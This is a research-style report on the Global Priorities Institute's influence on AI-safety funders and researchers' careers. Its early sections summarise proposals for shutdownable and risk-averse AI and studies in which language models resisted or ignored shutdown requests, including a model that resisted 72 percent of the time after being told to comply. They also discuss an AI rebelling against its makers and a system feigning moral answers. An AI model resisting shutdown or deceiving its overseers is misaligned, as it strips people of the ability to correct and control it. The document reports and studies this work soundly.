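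Thornley thanks Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt for suggesting another kind of problem case, in which the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it thinks, "If I resist and am still running, I must be strong enough to make ten paperclips." Resisting then looks better in the second column, and the argument for allowing shutdown no longer works. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his revised example, that attempt raises its chance of surviving the first timestep from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

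### The proposal after Oxford

The institute published Thornley's proposal as a working paper in 2025, the year the institute closed. Its staff page from early 2025 lists at least ten of the 35 people he thanks by name as staff, affiliates or scholars. He also thanks audiences at the Center for AI Safety and at the National University of Singapore, where he now works. The institute paid his salary and many of his critics came from there, but he was already discussing the proposal with people elsewhere.

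Thornley kept working on the idea after he left the institute. He revised the paper three times between September 2025 and July 2026, and at MIT he was scaling up the experiments. In November 2025 Bradford Saad, a former colleague at the institute, posted a piece about using gaps in an AI system's preferences to stop it from copying itself. Thornley lists the piece among the posts on his page. At least two former staff members were therefore working on the idea after the institute that had funded it closed.

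Thornley calls his method "constructive decision theory", according to the Future of Life Institute profile. He asks what preferences would make an agent safe and then looks for a way to train them, whereas decision theorists usually ask what a rational agent would choose. One result was his shutdown proposal. Another, described in the same profile, is a proposal to make AI systems risk-averse.

### "Risk-Averse AIs"

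Thornley developed the second proposal with MacAskill in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). The article is the only one on Forethought's *Elliott Thornley* page, so he probably worked on it as an outside collaborator.

They start from an AI system with goals its makers didn't intend, which is deciding whether to rebel. People could offer to pay it for cooperating. But if it values each extra dollar as much as the last, and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, then it will want more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI systems so that extra resources quickly lose their value. Their preferred measure of how much an AI values wealth *w* is:

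$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

The value never goes above 1, however large *w* becomes. The constant *α* measures how strongly the AI dislikes risk. Thornley and MacAskill use *α* = 0.01 as an example, with wealth in dollars.

Suppose a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it if it cooperates. Rebelling is worth about 0.5, and an offer of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). The offer is worth more than rebelling when *x* is a little over $393, so Thornley and MacAskill say that about $394 would be enough. Spread over time, that is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI put the chance of payment at 60 percent, about $180 would be enough.

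The bargain depends much more on trust than on money. If the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning and only a 49 percent chance of being paid, no sum is large enough, because even an infinite payment has a value of only 1. The bargain therefore can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with weaker systems first, paying them to admit to bad goals or help make later systems safe.

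Timidity was one of the unattractive responses to Beckstead and Thomas's paradox. An AI that prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe is extremely timid. Thornley and MacAskill agree that these preferences seem unwise, but they want the AI to have them. Timidity could make an AI safer, even though it looks like a flaw in a guide for philanthropists.

The greatest uncertainty is whether training in risk aversion would carry over to decisions that matter. Developers can offer an AI thousands of real dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, tested this. According to Forethought's article, risk aversion that models learned from small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly,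 to astronomically large ones. But a model's choice in a test may not match what it would do with real power. In the EA Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader said they would be surprised if current techniques could make the trait last in a superintelligent system. One of the authors replied that they were unsure too, but thought the odds good enough to justify trying.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend that frontier AI companies measure how risk-averse their models already are and start testing ways to make them more risk-averse. Thornley can try to influence this work from a university, with help from a former colleague whose current organization has contacts at those companies.

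### David Thorstad's case against the danger

Thorstad left the institute in 2023 and kept criticizing the arguments for giving existential risk such high priority. The next year, when a journal published his paper against the singularity hypothesis, Vanderbilt University's *Arguments against the singularity* (2024) offered him to journalists for comment. It added that he could also explain why people should focus on more immediate problems such as misinformation, deepfakes and election interference.

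His main recent argument concerns power. Many people fear that AI agents will try to take control because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that this argument tends to run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many agents are therefore likely to seek power.
3. They are likely to seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

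Only the third claim would establish an existential risk, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow from the other two. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still have other values that hold it back. People who expect a catastrophe have to show that AI systems will care remarkably little about what happens to humanity, not just that their values will be slightly wrong.

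Thorstad accepts that training often produces goals nobody intended, as when one agent learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. But he thinks such mistakes are typical of simple systems, and that language models understand far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

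The best reply is that a system can understand morality without caring about it. A capable system with bad goals would know which answer people wanted and have a reason to give it, so the refusal doesn't distinguish a good system from one that is pretending. Thornley and MacAskill make this worry central to their paper, and Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it. This weakens his reassurance about GPT-4o but doesn't prove the third claim. The probability of catastrophe remains uncertain, and a funder may think even a modest probability justifies a lot of spending.

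Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the theorem behind Thornley's work on shutdown. The theorem is, roughly, that an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. Thorstad objects that the agent in the theorem hasn't been asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when told to. An agent could also learn from a request that carrying on might be disastrous, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to reconsider if the disaster would harm its own goals.

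Thornley could answer that his design is a precaution in case an agent doesn't care about such requests. The dispute would then be about how likely that is and how much performance is worth giving up to guard against it.

### Evidence from shutdown tests

Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models some maths problems and told them partway through that their next step would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the researchers told the models to comply, two of those three almost always did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. In a separate test, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the study as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when they clearly understand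 the request and the reasons for it.

Four months later, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a test that leaves less room for misunderstanding (*ShutdownMod*, 2026). They inserted requests to stop into records of real and benchmark programming tasks, and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials on seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with human developers.

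Failure rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 percent of trials on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 0.4 percent in all three settings. These results mostly favour Thorstad, since several of the leading models nearly always stop when they can verify the request. But in the developers' sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had verified that the request was genuine, so a misunderstanding about who was asking can't explain them. Some models' responses gave finishing the task first as the reason.

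When it had no way to check, Fable 5 carried on in 23 percent of trials on the second benchmark. It was also one of the hardest models to fool. It stopped for only one of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26, so some apparent resistance is healthy suspicion. Thorstad and Thornley disagree about cases that could lead to catastrophe, and none of these tasks could have caused one.

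### Whether the institute spread one outlook

Thorstad's career suggests that the institute's people took different outlooks into their later work. The institute published his sceptical papers and kept him as an affiliate after he left. He writes that his conclusions may make work on existential risk less attractive to philanthropists and policymakers. If he persuades them, the institute's influence through him will have lowered the priority of AI risk, while its influence through Thornley raises it. Thornley told the Future of Life Institute that work on AI safety is "the most effective way to reduce existential risk".

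Thornley and Thorstad do not hold simply opposite views. In April 2026 Thornley published a post arguing that AI safety can be a "Pascal's mugging" even if the chance of doom is high. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify almost any sacrifice, and many people take it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Thorstad supports his doubts about treating AI agents as maximizers of a goal by citing Adam Bales, who was at the institute and is now at a frontier AI company.

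Thornley and Thorstad both state an argument as a list of premises and look for the one that fails, and both treat existential risk from AI as worth years of a philosopher's time. Someone who thinks the harms of today's AI deserve more attention could fairly complain that even Thorstad, the institute's sceptic, has spent much of his career on superintelligence.

One sceptic can't show how common his views were among his colleagues. Researchers who were more worried about AI may have tended to leave for funders and AI organizations, while those with doubts stayed in universities. Decision-makers would then hear mostly from the more worried researchers, even if opinion at the institute had been evenly divided. The known careers are too few to test this, and Thornley, who is among the most worried, has so far stayed in universities.

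## What the institute, its funders and its researchers said about influence

The Global Priorities Institute expected to influence the world mainly through academic research. Between 2018 and 2022 it described plans to write papers, start a new academic field and help its fellows into university careers. It did not describe a plan to send researchers to funders or AI companies, and it did not name AI as one of its main research areas until about 2023.

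### Founding an academic field

In November 2018 the Global Priorities Institute wrote that it wanted to establish global priorities research as an academic field so that policymakers and intergovernmental bodies could base their decisions on what would improve the world most.

This route is slow because a philosopher has to publish a paper and other academics have to take up the question before an official is likely to hear about it. The institute also chose topics partly for their value to the effective altruism community, whose donors could act on a result much sooner.

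The Global Priorities Institute published *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* in February 2019. The institute said that part of its mission was to bring effective altruism's research topics into the academic mainstream, so it particularly encouraged readers to respond with academic publications.

### What the funder paid for

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, described its first grant in similar terms. In February 2018 it recommended £2,410,953 over five years for foundational research to inform people and institutions trying to do as much good as possible. The figure includes a supplement from August 2019. The institute planned to hire three early-career fellows and two operations staff, move to a larger office, host visitors and hold seminars.

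The next grant, of $3,298,715, was for hiring more early-career fellows. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee that reviewed the proposal.

Four more grants followed. The amounts and categories below come from Open Philanthropy's list. The fourth grant's award date comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

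| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | General support, including three fellows | Other areas |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support, for more fellows | Other areas |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support | Other areas |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support | Global catastrophic risks |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs | Global catastrophic risks |
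| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operational costs | Global catastrophic risks |

The six grants total about $17.6 million. In describing them, Open Philanthropy did not mention AI research or any decision that the institute's work had changed.

That omission is weak evidence against influence. A funder publishes a grant page to explain what the money is for, not to record what its staff learned from the recipient. The institute's staff also reviewed the descriptions of the first three grants before publication, so those descriptions are not independent assessments.

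Open Philanthropy placed the third grant under its work to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future, so it valued the institute partly for the researchers the institute would add to the field. Open Philanthropy gave no sign that it hoped to hire them itself, although two of the institute's economists joined its staff within about two years.

The fourth grant was the first that Open Philanthropy classified under global catastrophic risks. The institute's priorities that year were forecasting and links with other disciplines, not AI. The new category may reflect a reorganization at the funder and doesn't show that the funder had asked for AI research.

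### Papers and university careers

In autumn 2021 the Global Priorities Institute advertised four-year posts for philosophers, starting in 2022. Its *Call for Applications* described the job as "a great way to launch an academic career". The institute said it was too young to have a placement record, but it was confident that its postdoctoral fellows would get tenure-track jobs, which can become permanent, at the very best research universities.

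The promise in the advert shows which careers the institute regarded as successful and what kind of applicant it hoped to attract, although an employer has reason to sound confident when advertising a job. Of the seven postdoctoral fellows who joined between autumn 2020 and January 2022, three now have university posts, two went to Coefficient Giving and Google DeepMind, and two have no known later post.

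In its plans for 2022, the Global Priorities Institute gave the fullest account of how it intended to have influence. It called research papers its "bread-and-butter product" and wrote that its other routes to influence depended on them, because there is little point in outreach without good research to discuss. In the academic year 2020–21, its researchers finished seven working papers, submitted seven to leading journals and had two accepted. The institute also had promises of 33 chapters for *Essays on Longtermism*, 29 of them from outside authors.

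The institute worried about becoming too "ivory-tower", meaning that it would follow the interests of academics and neglect those of people who make practical decisions in effective altruism. It planned more direct conversations between its researchers and those decision-makers.

However, these conversations were meant to steer the institute's research. If a grantmaker told a philosopher which questions mattered, and the philosopher then wrote a paper on one of them, the grantmaker influenced the institute first. Their later agreement would be poor evidence that the paper had persuaded the grantmaker.

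The institute also wanted its ideas to reach the effective altruism community, which it said several of its key routes to impact ran through. It planned talks, podcasts and short summaries of its most important papers. A donor might then learn an argument from a summary or a talk without reading the journal article, which would make the article's influence hard to trace.

At the start of 2022, after four years of work, the institute did not know how well any of this was working and had no figures of its own on whether its papers had changed what donors did. It had a reasonably clear idea of what it hoped to help bring about over roughly fifty years, but no agreed numerical measures of progress towards its nearer goals. It counted its papers, but called this measure crude because it ignored their quality, citations and effect on philanthropy. It began designing better measures in 2021 but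 stopped when its research manager resigned.

### How AI became part of the agenda

AI was a late addition to this programme. The institute's 2018 update includes abstracts of ten working papers, none about AI. Several deal with moral uncertainty, and others with infinite populations or the chance that humanity will soon die out.

The most practical of the ten is by Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who now works on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants. He studied hand-powered water pumps in rural Tanzania, which more than 500 organizations had installed with little coordination. He estimated that if villages used the same kind of pump, the share of working pumps would rise by six percentage points, partly because neighbours could then maintain them more cheaply. It is careful work on what happens when many organizations pay for the same thing, which is also a problem for AI safety funders,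 but any expertise he took from it to his present job was not in AI.

The institute's economists wrote about AI before its philosophers did. By 2020 Philip Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek had reviewed research on how AI might affect economic growth. The institute's plans for 2022 include abstracts of eight recent papers, seven of them by philosophers, and none of the eight is about risks from AI. One is Teruji Thomas's "Simulation Expectation", which argues that each of us is much more likely to be living in a computer simulation than at the ground level of reality. The institute later filed the paper under digital minds, so the headings on its closing page make its interest in AI look earlier than it was.

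In 2023, Eva Vivalt set out five aims as incoming director. The first three were research on decisions under uncertainty, more empirical work, and a larger network of economists. AI came under the fourth, exploring new fields and topics. She wrote that the philosophy and economics teams were looking into whether they could contribute anything useful on AI, since it might have very large consequences in the near future.

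The change came within about a year. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an undated agenda online by April 2024, calls AI "a new focus area for us". The first of its three topics is catastrophe, including extinction, loss of human control and dictatorships that use AI to stay in power. The second is AI's effect on the long-term course of civilization, for example by fixing one set of values in place for a very long time. The third is digital minds, meaning AI systems that might themselves matter morally.

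The institute invited careful arguments that AI would not cause a catastrophe, and was as interested in them as in careful arguments that it would. This is consistent with its publication of David Thorstad's sceptical papers.

One part of the agenda applies the institute's original question to AI. To decide whether to spend money on reducing the danger from AI, a funder needs to estimate how much good the money would do there and elsewhere, as well as how large the danger is. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and $10 million would lower that to 4.99 percent. If the same money could cut the risk of an equally bad pandemic from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, spending it on pandemics would reduce risk ten times as much, even though the danger from AI is larger.

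The institute had also changed its reasons for working on such risks. Longtermism was its main research focus in its early years, but in the AI agenda it wrote that people don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify spending a great deal on safety. Even a government that counts only the lives of people alive today would want to avoid a catastrophe that killed most of them.

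Much of the earlier work cited in the agenda came from outside the institute. It includes forecasts of transformative AI by Ajeya Cotra and an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, and research from Anthropic on training and testing AI systems. Cotra's first forecast dates from 2020, at least three years before the institute described AI as a focus area. So the institute can't have been the first to persuade its main funder to take AI seriously, though it could still have changed how the funder thought about particular questions, such as digital minds.

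The dates on the Global Priorities Institute's closing page fit a late turn to AI. Of the 13 philosophy papers under risks from AI, one is from 2023, nine are from 2024 and three are from 2025. None of the papers under digital minds has a date before 2024. Philosophy journals are slow to publish, so the research started earlier than these dates suggest. Thorstad's work on how quickly AI could improve, for example, was already circulating in 2022.

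### The 2024 agendas and the people behind them

In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) released separate research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. Its *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) begins with the long-term future. The second section covers minds and wellbeing, particularly those of animals and digital minds, and the third covers the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. General questions about how to set priorities come last. The economics agenda includes AI among several applied topics, along with growth, population and inequality. The psychology agenda lists AI as one of the technologies about which people will have to make critical decisions.

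One reader asked why the institute was broadening its agenda when its money seemed to be running short. Vivalt replied that funding was "not as free as it was previously", but that the institute had other funders besides Open Philanthropy and the dates of Open Philanthropy's grants were misleading. She had already resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales was about to become acting director.

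She attributed the new subjects to hiring. The institute had hired a few people in AI and in psychology, who started on their own research straight away and also helped to write the agenda. She called the agenda "naturally driven by the hires we already made".

The new researchers therefore helped turn the institute towards AI at least as much as it drew them to the subject. The director described this selection effect, which makes it harder to credit the institute with the later AI careers of people it hired in 2023 or 2024. The institute may still have given them time, colleagues and a reputation that they would otherwise have lacked.

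Vivalt also wrote that the institute would have its impact mainly through work with researchers at other universities, a different route from the one in the plans for 2022. Academics are spread across many universities, and even the institute's own postdoctoral and predoctoral fellows would become faculty elsewhere over time. If the institute succeeded, most of its impact would eventually have to come from outside Oxford.

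This is a plan for influence through people, specifically professors. Vivalt was answering a sceptical question about the institute's finances, so she had reason to present the growth of outside research as a sign of success. But she held the same view before that question, since her aims in 2023 included a larger network of outside economists.

Another reader was more interested in improving the judgment of AI systems, which he thought easier than improving human judgment. When Vivalt asked what he had in mind, he cited Amanda Askell, who moved from philosophy to machine learning and now helps shape the personality of Anthropic's Claude. He estimated that Claude had at least 100,000 direct users at the time. A philosopher in that job can affect what an AI system tells all of them without having to persuade officials or donors. The institute's 2024 announcement contains no plan to place its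 researchers in such jobs, although Bales later joined Google DeepMind.

By the time the institute closed, its description of its mission no longer mentioned policymakers. The stated aims were to answer questions that matter to people trying to do the most good and to get more academics to work on them. The closing page lists the universities where the institute's predoctoral fellows went to do PhDs. It lists no moves to funders or AI organizations, although at least two of the institute's economists had joined Coefficient Giving by then. It also omits the postdoctoral fellows' university jobs, so the omissions weren't limited to careers that didn't match the institute's plans.

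### What researchers said about their own influence

The strongest first-hand claim that the institute's research changed a funder's behaviour concerns the timing of donations. It appears in a comment on the institute's plans for 2022, after a reader asked what the papers were supposed to achieve. The commenter was a PhD student who had worked on how philanthropists should spread their spending over time and reviewed the literature on economic growth under AI. Philip Trammell did both, so he is almost certainly the commenter.

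According to the comment, this work motivated Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, to launch the Patient Philanthropy Fund. The fund invests donations so it can give them away later. A few larger philanthropists had also told the writer that the research at least somewhat affected how they thought about when to give.

The first claim is more credible than a general statement about impact because it is specific enough for Founders Pledge to confirm or deny. The second is weaker because people tend to be polite when they talk to researchers about their work. Neither claim is about AI, and neither separates the two channels, since the philanthropists were evidently in contact with the author as well as aware of the research.

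The same comment gives some evidence of influence through teaching. The review on growth was going to be part of an online course on the economics of AI, and professors at Yale and the University of Michigan were offering courses on longtermism that drew largely on the institute's papers. Students could take what they learned to jobs at AI companies, and records of the institute's staff would not show this influence.

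The writer apologized in case this sounded self-congratulatory, then warned against judging research too much by its clearest successes. The writer's view was that most philosophers have almost no impact, while a few, such as Locke and Marx, have an enormous one, often long after they die. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the institute's influence very hard to disprove, because if the effects may take a century to appear, a lack of results after seven years is weak evidence against it.

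Former researchers have said much less about why they left. Vivalt gave personal reasons. Benjamin Tereick states on his website only that he left academic research in 2023. Elliott Thornley has given his reasons for working on AI safety, but these explain his choice of subject, not a change of employer. As far as is known, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Tereick and Bales have not said publicly what they took from the institute to their present jobs.

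No one at Coefficient Giving is known to have said that a paper from the institute changed an AI grant. Grantmakers rarely publish the sources of their opinions, and they may have forgotten where they first came across an argument by the time they approve a grant.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Open Philanthropy surveyed a larger group about what had influenced them. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports the responses of people who worked, or were interested in working, on problems that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered important. Many worked on AI risk or planned to.

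Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey, and 217 (about 90 percent) responded. It asked well-connected advisers to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good, and preferred those who had come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017. It paid each respondent $200 for answering questions that probably took about three hours.

Respondents first listed up to four factors, from their teens onwards, that had most increased the good they expected to do. According to Open Philanthropy, they gave 867 answers. About 38 percent named a specific person, or an organization, text or discussion group connected with effective altruism or similar ideas. The rest ranged from a supportive family to medical school.

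Within that 38 percent, Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, gives roughly this division of credit:

| Kind of influence | Share of credit | Approximate number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 40% | 130 |
| Direct contact with specific people | 30% | 100 |
| Books, articles and other texts | 15% | 50 |
| Local groups and discussion sites | 10% | 33 |

The last column is simple multiplication. The shares don't add up to 100 percent because Rose rounded them. Contact with people received about twice as much credit as texts, which at first seems to favour the person channel.

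But the organizations in the first row also influence people through what they publish. If someone wrote that they had found 80,000 Hours online, Rose credited an organization. 80,000 Hours publishes much of its career advice as articles on its website, so some of those 130 answers are about reading. If only 50 of them were, texts would have received as much credit as direct contact.

The question was also broader than this report's. Respondents were explaining what had helped them do more good, not what had changed their view of how important AI is. Their answers could include a friend who encouraged them to apply for a job.

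In another part of the survey, respondents rated 34 organizations, texts and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy released only the ten highest scores on each measure, to avoid embarrassing the others, and there is no published score for the Global Priorities Institute. Rose names the influences that did well on several measures, including 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, but does not name the Global Priorities Institute.

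Open Philanthropy suggests that the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were likely part of the reason so many respondents had done graduate work at Oxford. If so, one effect of the institute by 2020 was to bring people with shared interests to the same city.

The survey was too early to show much more. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, and the institute opened only in 2018. Two to four years often passed between someone's first contact with these ideas and the point when an adviser might recommend that person. A student who discovered the institute's papers in 2019 would probably not have been ready for such a survey until 2021 or later. Most of the institute's work on AI risk also did not exist when the survey was done.

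The survey also favoured success stories, since people who had considered this kind of work and decided against it were unlikely to be invited. Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the organizations that respondents were rating, could see who had given each answer. To give more weight to respondents with promising careers, it asked advisers to estimate how much good each respondent would do. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which had set the size of the institute's grant that April, helped make those estimates. The weighting hardly changed the balance between people, organizations and texts, so the estimates probably matter little for the comparison above.

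Larger surveys of the effective altruism community also found that personal contact was important. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 58.0 percent of respondents chose 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, 44.0 percent personal contact and 36.8 percent local groups. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that more engaged respondents were more likely to call personal contacts a good influence, and also more likely to call them a bad one.

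## Whether people or papers carried more influence

Most studies of how research reaches its users are about science and industry. They differ on how much this depends on researchers changing jobs, and the effect of job changes is hard to show even in studies that count them carefully.

*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used a survey of industrial research and development in US manufacturing. The answers suggested that firms learn from public research mainly through published papers and reports, public conferences and meetings, informal exchange of information, and consulting. Hiring was not among these main channels. Public research helped firms finish existing projects about as much as it suggested new ones.

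Researchers can meet people at firms through conferences, informal exchange and consulting, without taking a new job. Comparing only papers and hires therefore leaves out a good deal. For example, a grantmaker who asks an economist still working at Oxford to check a draft gets much of what a new colleague would offer on that question.

Unlike a manufacturer, which can test a new material in its own laboratory, a funder cannot test what it reads about tiny chances of enormous outcomes. It may therefore rely more on the author's judgment, or on that of someone it trusts. If so, personal contact should matter more for the Global Priorities Institute's research than for most of the research manufacturers use.

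The argument for hiring is mainly about skills. *Evaluating the social economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Zellner, 2002) argues that studies of basic research pay too much attention to propositional knowledge, meaning results that someone can write down. Zellner thinks the general problem-solving procedures behind those results are also useful outside science, and that innovative firms need them for their own research. *The economic effects of basic research* (Zellner, 2003) follows this up by looking at scientists who left the Max Planck Society, a German network of research institutes, for industry. It treats such moves as a way to transfer the knowledge that scientists carry with them.

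Anyone can read in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper one of the institute's results, that faster economic growth can lower the total risk of a catastrophe. Noticing that the result fails if safety work doesn't speed up too takes a different kind of knowledge, which people develop over years of seminars where colleagues look for the weak premise.

Former fellows probably took useful skills to their new jobs, but it is harder to show that they owed those skills to the institute, because many philosophy and economics departments teach people to find weak premises. A chemist, by contrast, may learn a technique that only a few laboratories can teach.

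Newer work on AI researchers has mostly counted moves. According to AI Index (2021), 33 AI faculty members, 28 of them tenured, left North American universities for industry in 2019, down from 42 in 2018. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) uses publication records and finds a growing flow from academia to industry. It suggests that deep learning specialists want the data and computing equipment that companies have, and that companies want techniques that fit their business.

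Of the institute's 16 former staff with known destinations, 11 are at universities, perhaps partly because moral philosophers don't need industry's data or equipment. North American universities lost more AI faculty to industry in one year than the total number of researchers the institute is known to have employed in seven years.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* analyses many researchers' careers but leaves open whether things would have been different if they had stayed in academia. A complete list of where the institute's staff went would leave the same question open. Judging how much influence a move had requires some idea of what the new employer would have done without that person.

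### Four tests for a career

Four questions can narrow the gap, although they can't close it:

1. **Timing.** Did the organization already give the subject this priority before the person arrived?
2. **Selection.** Did the person hold these views, or belong to the effective altruism movement, before joining the institute?
3. **Task.** Did the organization hire the person to do what the institute had taught them or paid them to do?
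4. **Content.** Does an idea from the institute appear in the person's later decisions or writing?

A priority or interest that predates the institute's involvement counts against its influence, while a matching job or a recognizable idea counts in its favour. None of these tests measures the size of an effect, because an organization could hire someone for what they learned in Oxford and then reject all their proposals.

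The content test is also biased toward ideas that a reader can recognize on a page, so it will miss the problem-solving skills that Zellner thinks people have overlooked. For example, it would not detect the influence of a former fellow who talked colleagues out of a bad grant without leaving a written record.

### When the funder took up AI

Coefficient Giving, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, made AI risk a priority almost three years before the Global Priorities Institute formally opened. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), from GiveWell, the charity evaluator where the funder began, dates the decision to a March 2015 update. In August 2015 the funder awarded $1,186,000 for research on making AI robust and beneficial, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

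| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Holden Karnofsky, later a leader of the funder, first hears about AI risk |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes a long sceptical case |
| January 2014 | The funder starts a brief investigation |
| March 2015 | The funder names AI risk as a priority cause |
| August 2015 | The funder awards $1,186,000 for AI safety research |
| 2016 | The funder makes AI risk a major priority for its senior staff's time |
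| January 2018 | The institute formally opens |
| April 2021 | Emily Oehlsen joins the funder |
| 2022–2023 | Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Benjamin Tereick join the funder |

By spring 2017, Open Philanthropy also had a program officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey, so neither the institute's papers nor its people played a part in the original decision.

Karnofsky writes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that people from the community that later became effective altruism told him about the danger in 2007. He found it fascinating but assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring it, even if he didn't know the reasons.

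His view began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking silly, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to arguments he already knew, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised the book, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the critics' objections weak. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

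A book helped to change the priorities of a funder that had not hired its author, but the people who discussed it also helped to change Karnofsky's mind. He already knew the book's arguments. He learned most from how experts reacted to it, and he heard about some of those reactions from friends in the field.

A paper from the institute could have influenced the funder in the same way. When a good journal publishes an argument and nobody finds a fatal flaw, a grantmaker has more reason to trust it, even if they already knew it. This fits the institute's plan to bring the movement's questions into mainstream academic research.

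By 2016, however, Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise on AI risk, and he planned to give less weight to a lack of expert endorsements in future. So the funder's need for academic approval on AI had fallen before the institute opened.

The funder already cared about AI safety before the institute opened, but former fellows or papers could still have changed its later choices. It made most of its decisions about how much to spend, and on which AI risks, after that. In 2025 it committed $351 million to AI safety, about 300 times its grant of August 2015.

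### The tests applied to eight careers

The table below applies the four tests to the people with the clearest moves towards funders or work on AI. "Not known" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Person and later organization | Did the organization take up the subject first? | Was the person interested first? | Does the job match the institute's work? | Does an institute idea appear later? |
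|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving | Yes | Probably | Partly | Not known |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Coefficient Giving | Yes | Not known | Partly | Not known |
| Benjamin Tereick, Coefficient Giving | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not known |
| William MacAskill, Forethought | No, he co-founded it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patrick Butlin, Eleos AI | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not known |
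| Lucius Caviola, University of Cambridge | Not known | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Adam Bales, Google DeepMind | Probably | Not known | Probably | Not known |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI and an investment fund | Yes, at OpenAI | Yes | No | Little sign of it |

MacAskill is the only one of the eight who clearly both helped set an organization's priorities and brought it ideas from his research at the institute. But the institute influenced his views less than it did the others', because he co-founded it and shaped its agenda from the start.

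The argument that the institute influenced the funder through Tereick is that the funder hired him to run forecasting, which he had studied at the institute. But there is no public record of a method he developed in Oxford changing a grant decision.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan moved to AI only years after he left the institute, when the funder was expanding its AI programme. That opportunity explains the timing better than anything he learned in Oxford, even though he is not known to have been interested in AI before he joined the institute. His first job at the funder, comparing causes within global health, did use the institute's basic question.

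Selection is the hardest test to apply because few people publish dated accounts of their beliefs. The organizations' hiring gives some indirect evidence. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the growth of effective altruism had already brought the funder strong job candidates, and he called the movement the closest thing the funder had to a natural "peer group".

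The institute looked for interest in the same movement when it hired its first fellows. The institute and the funder therefore recruited from the same small group, and someone who moved from the institute to the funder might have been a good candidate for the second job without having held the first. This is a reason for caution about all such moves, though it does not show that any particular person had settled their views before coming to Oxford.

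### A paper used without hiring its author

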